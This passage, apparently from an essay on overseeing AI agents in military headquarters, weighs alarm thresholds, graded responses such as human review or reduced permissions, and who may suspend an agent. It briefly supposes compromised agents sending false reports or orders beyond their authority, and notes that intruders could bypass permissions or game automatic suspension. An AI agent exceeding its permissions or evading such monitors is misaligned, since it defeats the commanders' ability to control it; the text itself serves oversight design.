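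The same alarm can justify a stop when there is other evidence of danger. Suppose intelligence officers learn that an intruder has entered the network and estimate that 1,000 runs in a million are now harmful instead of ten. The probability that a run that sets off an alarm is harmful then rises to about 9%. The staff who set the threshold therefore need to hear about such warnings quickly.

Suspending an agent can also do more harm in combat. Suspending the supply agent might delay a report by an hour in barracks, but leave a unit without ammunition during an attack. If a miss is then only five times as harmful as a stop, the threshold rises to 17%, and if the two are equally harmful, it rises to 50%. The harm also depends on whether people can take over. If the staff who used to write Transportation Command's morning summary have moved to other jobs, suspending the bot that replaced them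 leaves the commander with no summary.

These harms are hard to estimate, and a commander under pressure may underestimate the harm from a miss because it is less immediate. A headquarters should at least agree on rough ratios between them before an operation. The rule also assumes that stopping the agent prevents all the harm, but the agent may already have sent a false report to ten other agents by the time an alarm sounds.

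### Graded responses

Instead of suspending the agent after an alarm, staff can switch on extra logging, ask a person to review the run, or remove some of the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read data but not propose moves. These responses disrupt work less than suspension does, but they also prevent less harm.

Suppose that an unnecessary suspension costs 1 unit and a miss costs 50. With invented figures for the other responses, the same kind of comparison gives the response with the lowest expected cost at each probability:

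| Response | Cost if the run is harmless | Share of harm prevented | Best choice when the probability of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra logging** | 0.0001 | 5% | 0.004% to 0.026% |
| **Human review** | 0.01 | 80% | 0.026% to 3.7% |
| **Reduced permissions** | 0.2 | 90% | 3.7% to 14% |
| **Suspension** | 1 | 100% | Above 14% |

A single alarm, at 0.095%, now justifies a human review. The threshold for suspension rises from 2% to 14%, because reducing the agent's permissions would prevent most of the harm with a fifth of the disruption. The higher threshold depends on the agent staying within its reduced permissions. If an intruder could bypass them, the threshold would be much lower.

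The table makes human review look like little work, but 10,000 reviews a day would still need those 100 people. If only ten are available, they can check about 1,000 alarms a day, so the ranking determines which ones get checked. Review can prevent harm only if the agent's proposal waits for the reviewer. Even then, the reviewer may be tempted to clear it as quickly as the watch officer approved B Company's move.

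Kumar and colleagues provide some civilian evidence for graded responses. Their agent fully completed 80.3% of its tasks without intervention. Stopping every flagged run would have cut the output text by 28% but lowered the completion rate to 72.3%, because some of those runs would have succeeded. When a stronger model instead inspected flagged runs and corrected the agent, the completion rate rose to 84.5%. This recovered 23 failed tasks, but 8 of the 46 successful runs that the monitor had wrongly flagged failed when repeated with the intervention. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the agent does not behave identically each time. The agent was also working on desktop tasks, which can be repeated, while an order to a unit often cannot be undone.

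### Who may suspend an agent

One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI requires the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not specify who should decide to deactivate it. No armed force appears to have published detailed rules on this for its agents. Civilian organisations may offer little guidance, since only 21% of companies in a Deloitte survey cited by Wang and colleagues reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

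Who receives an alarm affects how well it is judged. Cybersecurity staff may recognise an intrusion but not know that an operation has just begun, while the operations officer may have the opposite problem. The watch officer is closest to the agent's work but is already busy approving its proposals. It would be sensible to send serious alarms to both the operations and cybersecurity staff, with one named person responsible for the decision.

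That person may have very little time to act. If a rule about stale data had raised an alarm when the agent recommended B Company at 03:52:40, staff would have had just over seven minutes before the company left, so an alarm that took ten minutes to reach the operations officer would have come too late. Richard and colleagues cite research on people who supervise remote vehicles and other automated systems, in which the time available was one of the best predictors of whether they could take over successfully, often better than experience. People who have only been monitoring a system also need time to work out what it is doing before they can intervene.

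The authority to act on an alarm should depend on how disruptive the action is. Software or the watch officer could immediately hold a single proposal, since it is easy to release. The operations officer could reduce an agent's permissions or suspend it. Suspending every agent that uses the same model might stop much of the headquarters' work, so the commander should normally make that decision, or a named deputy if the commander is unreachable. In a coalition, the headquarters could refuse messages from an ally's agent, but only the ally could suspend it.

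Automatic suspension is faster, but an enemy who learned what triggers it could use false data to shut down agents at a critical moment. It is best reserved for clear violations with serious consequences, such as an agent trying to send an order it has no authority to give. Staff should preserve a suspended agent's memory and unfinished tasks for investigators, and they need to know which orders have already gone out. Someone must also approve the restart, preferably after finding out what caused the alarm.

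The log should record each alarm, who received it, what they did and why. At OpenAI, staff missed or did not act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and military investigators would want to know whether something similar had happened. But such records can be unfair to the person who dismissed the alarm. A detector that catches 95% of harmful runs will nearly always have flagged the one that ended in disaster, and an officer who cleared it will look careless. To judge that officer fairly, investigators would also need to see the other 10,000 alarms from that day and how many people were on duty to check them.
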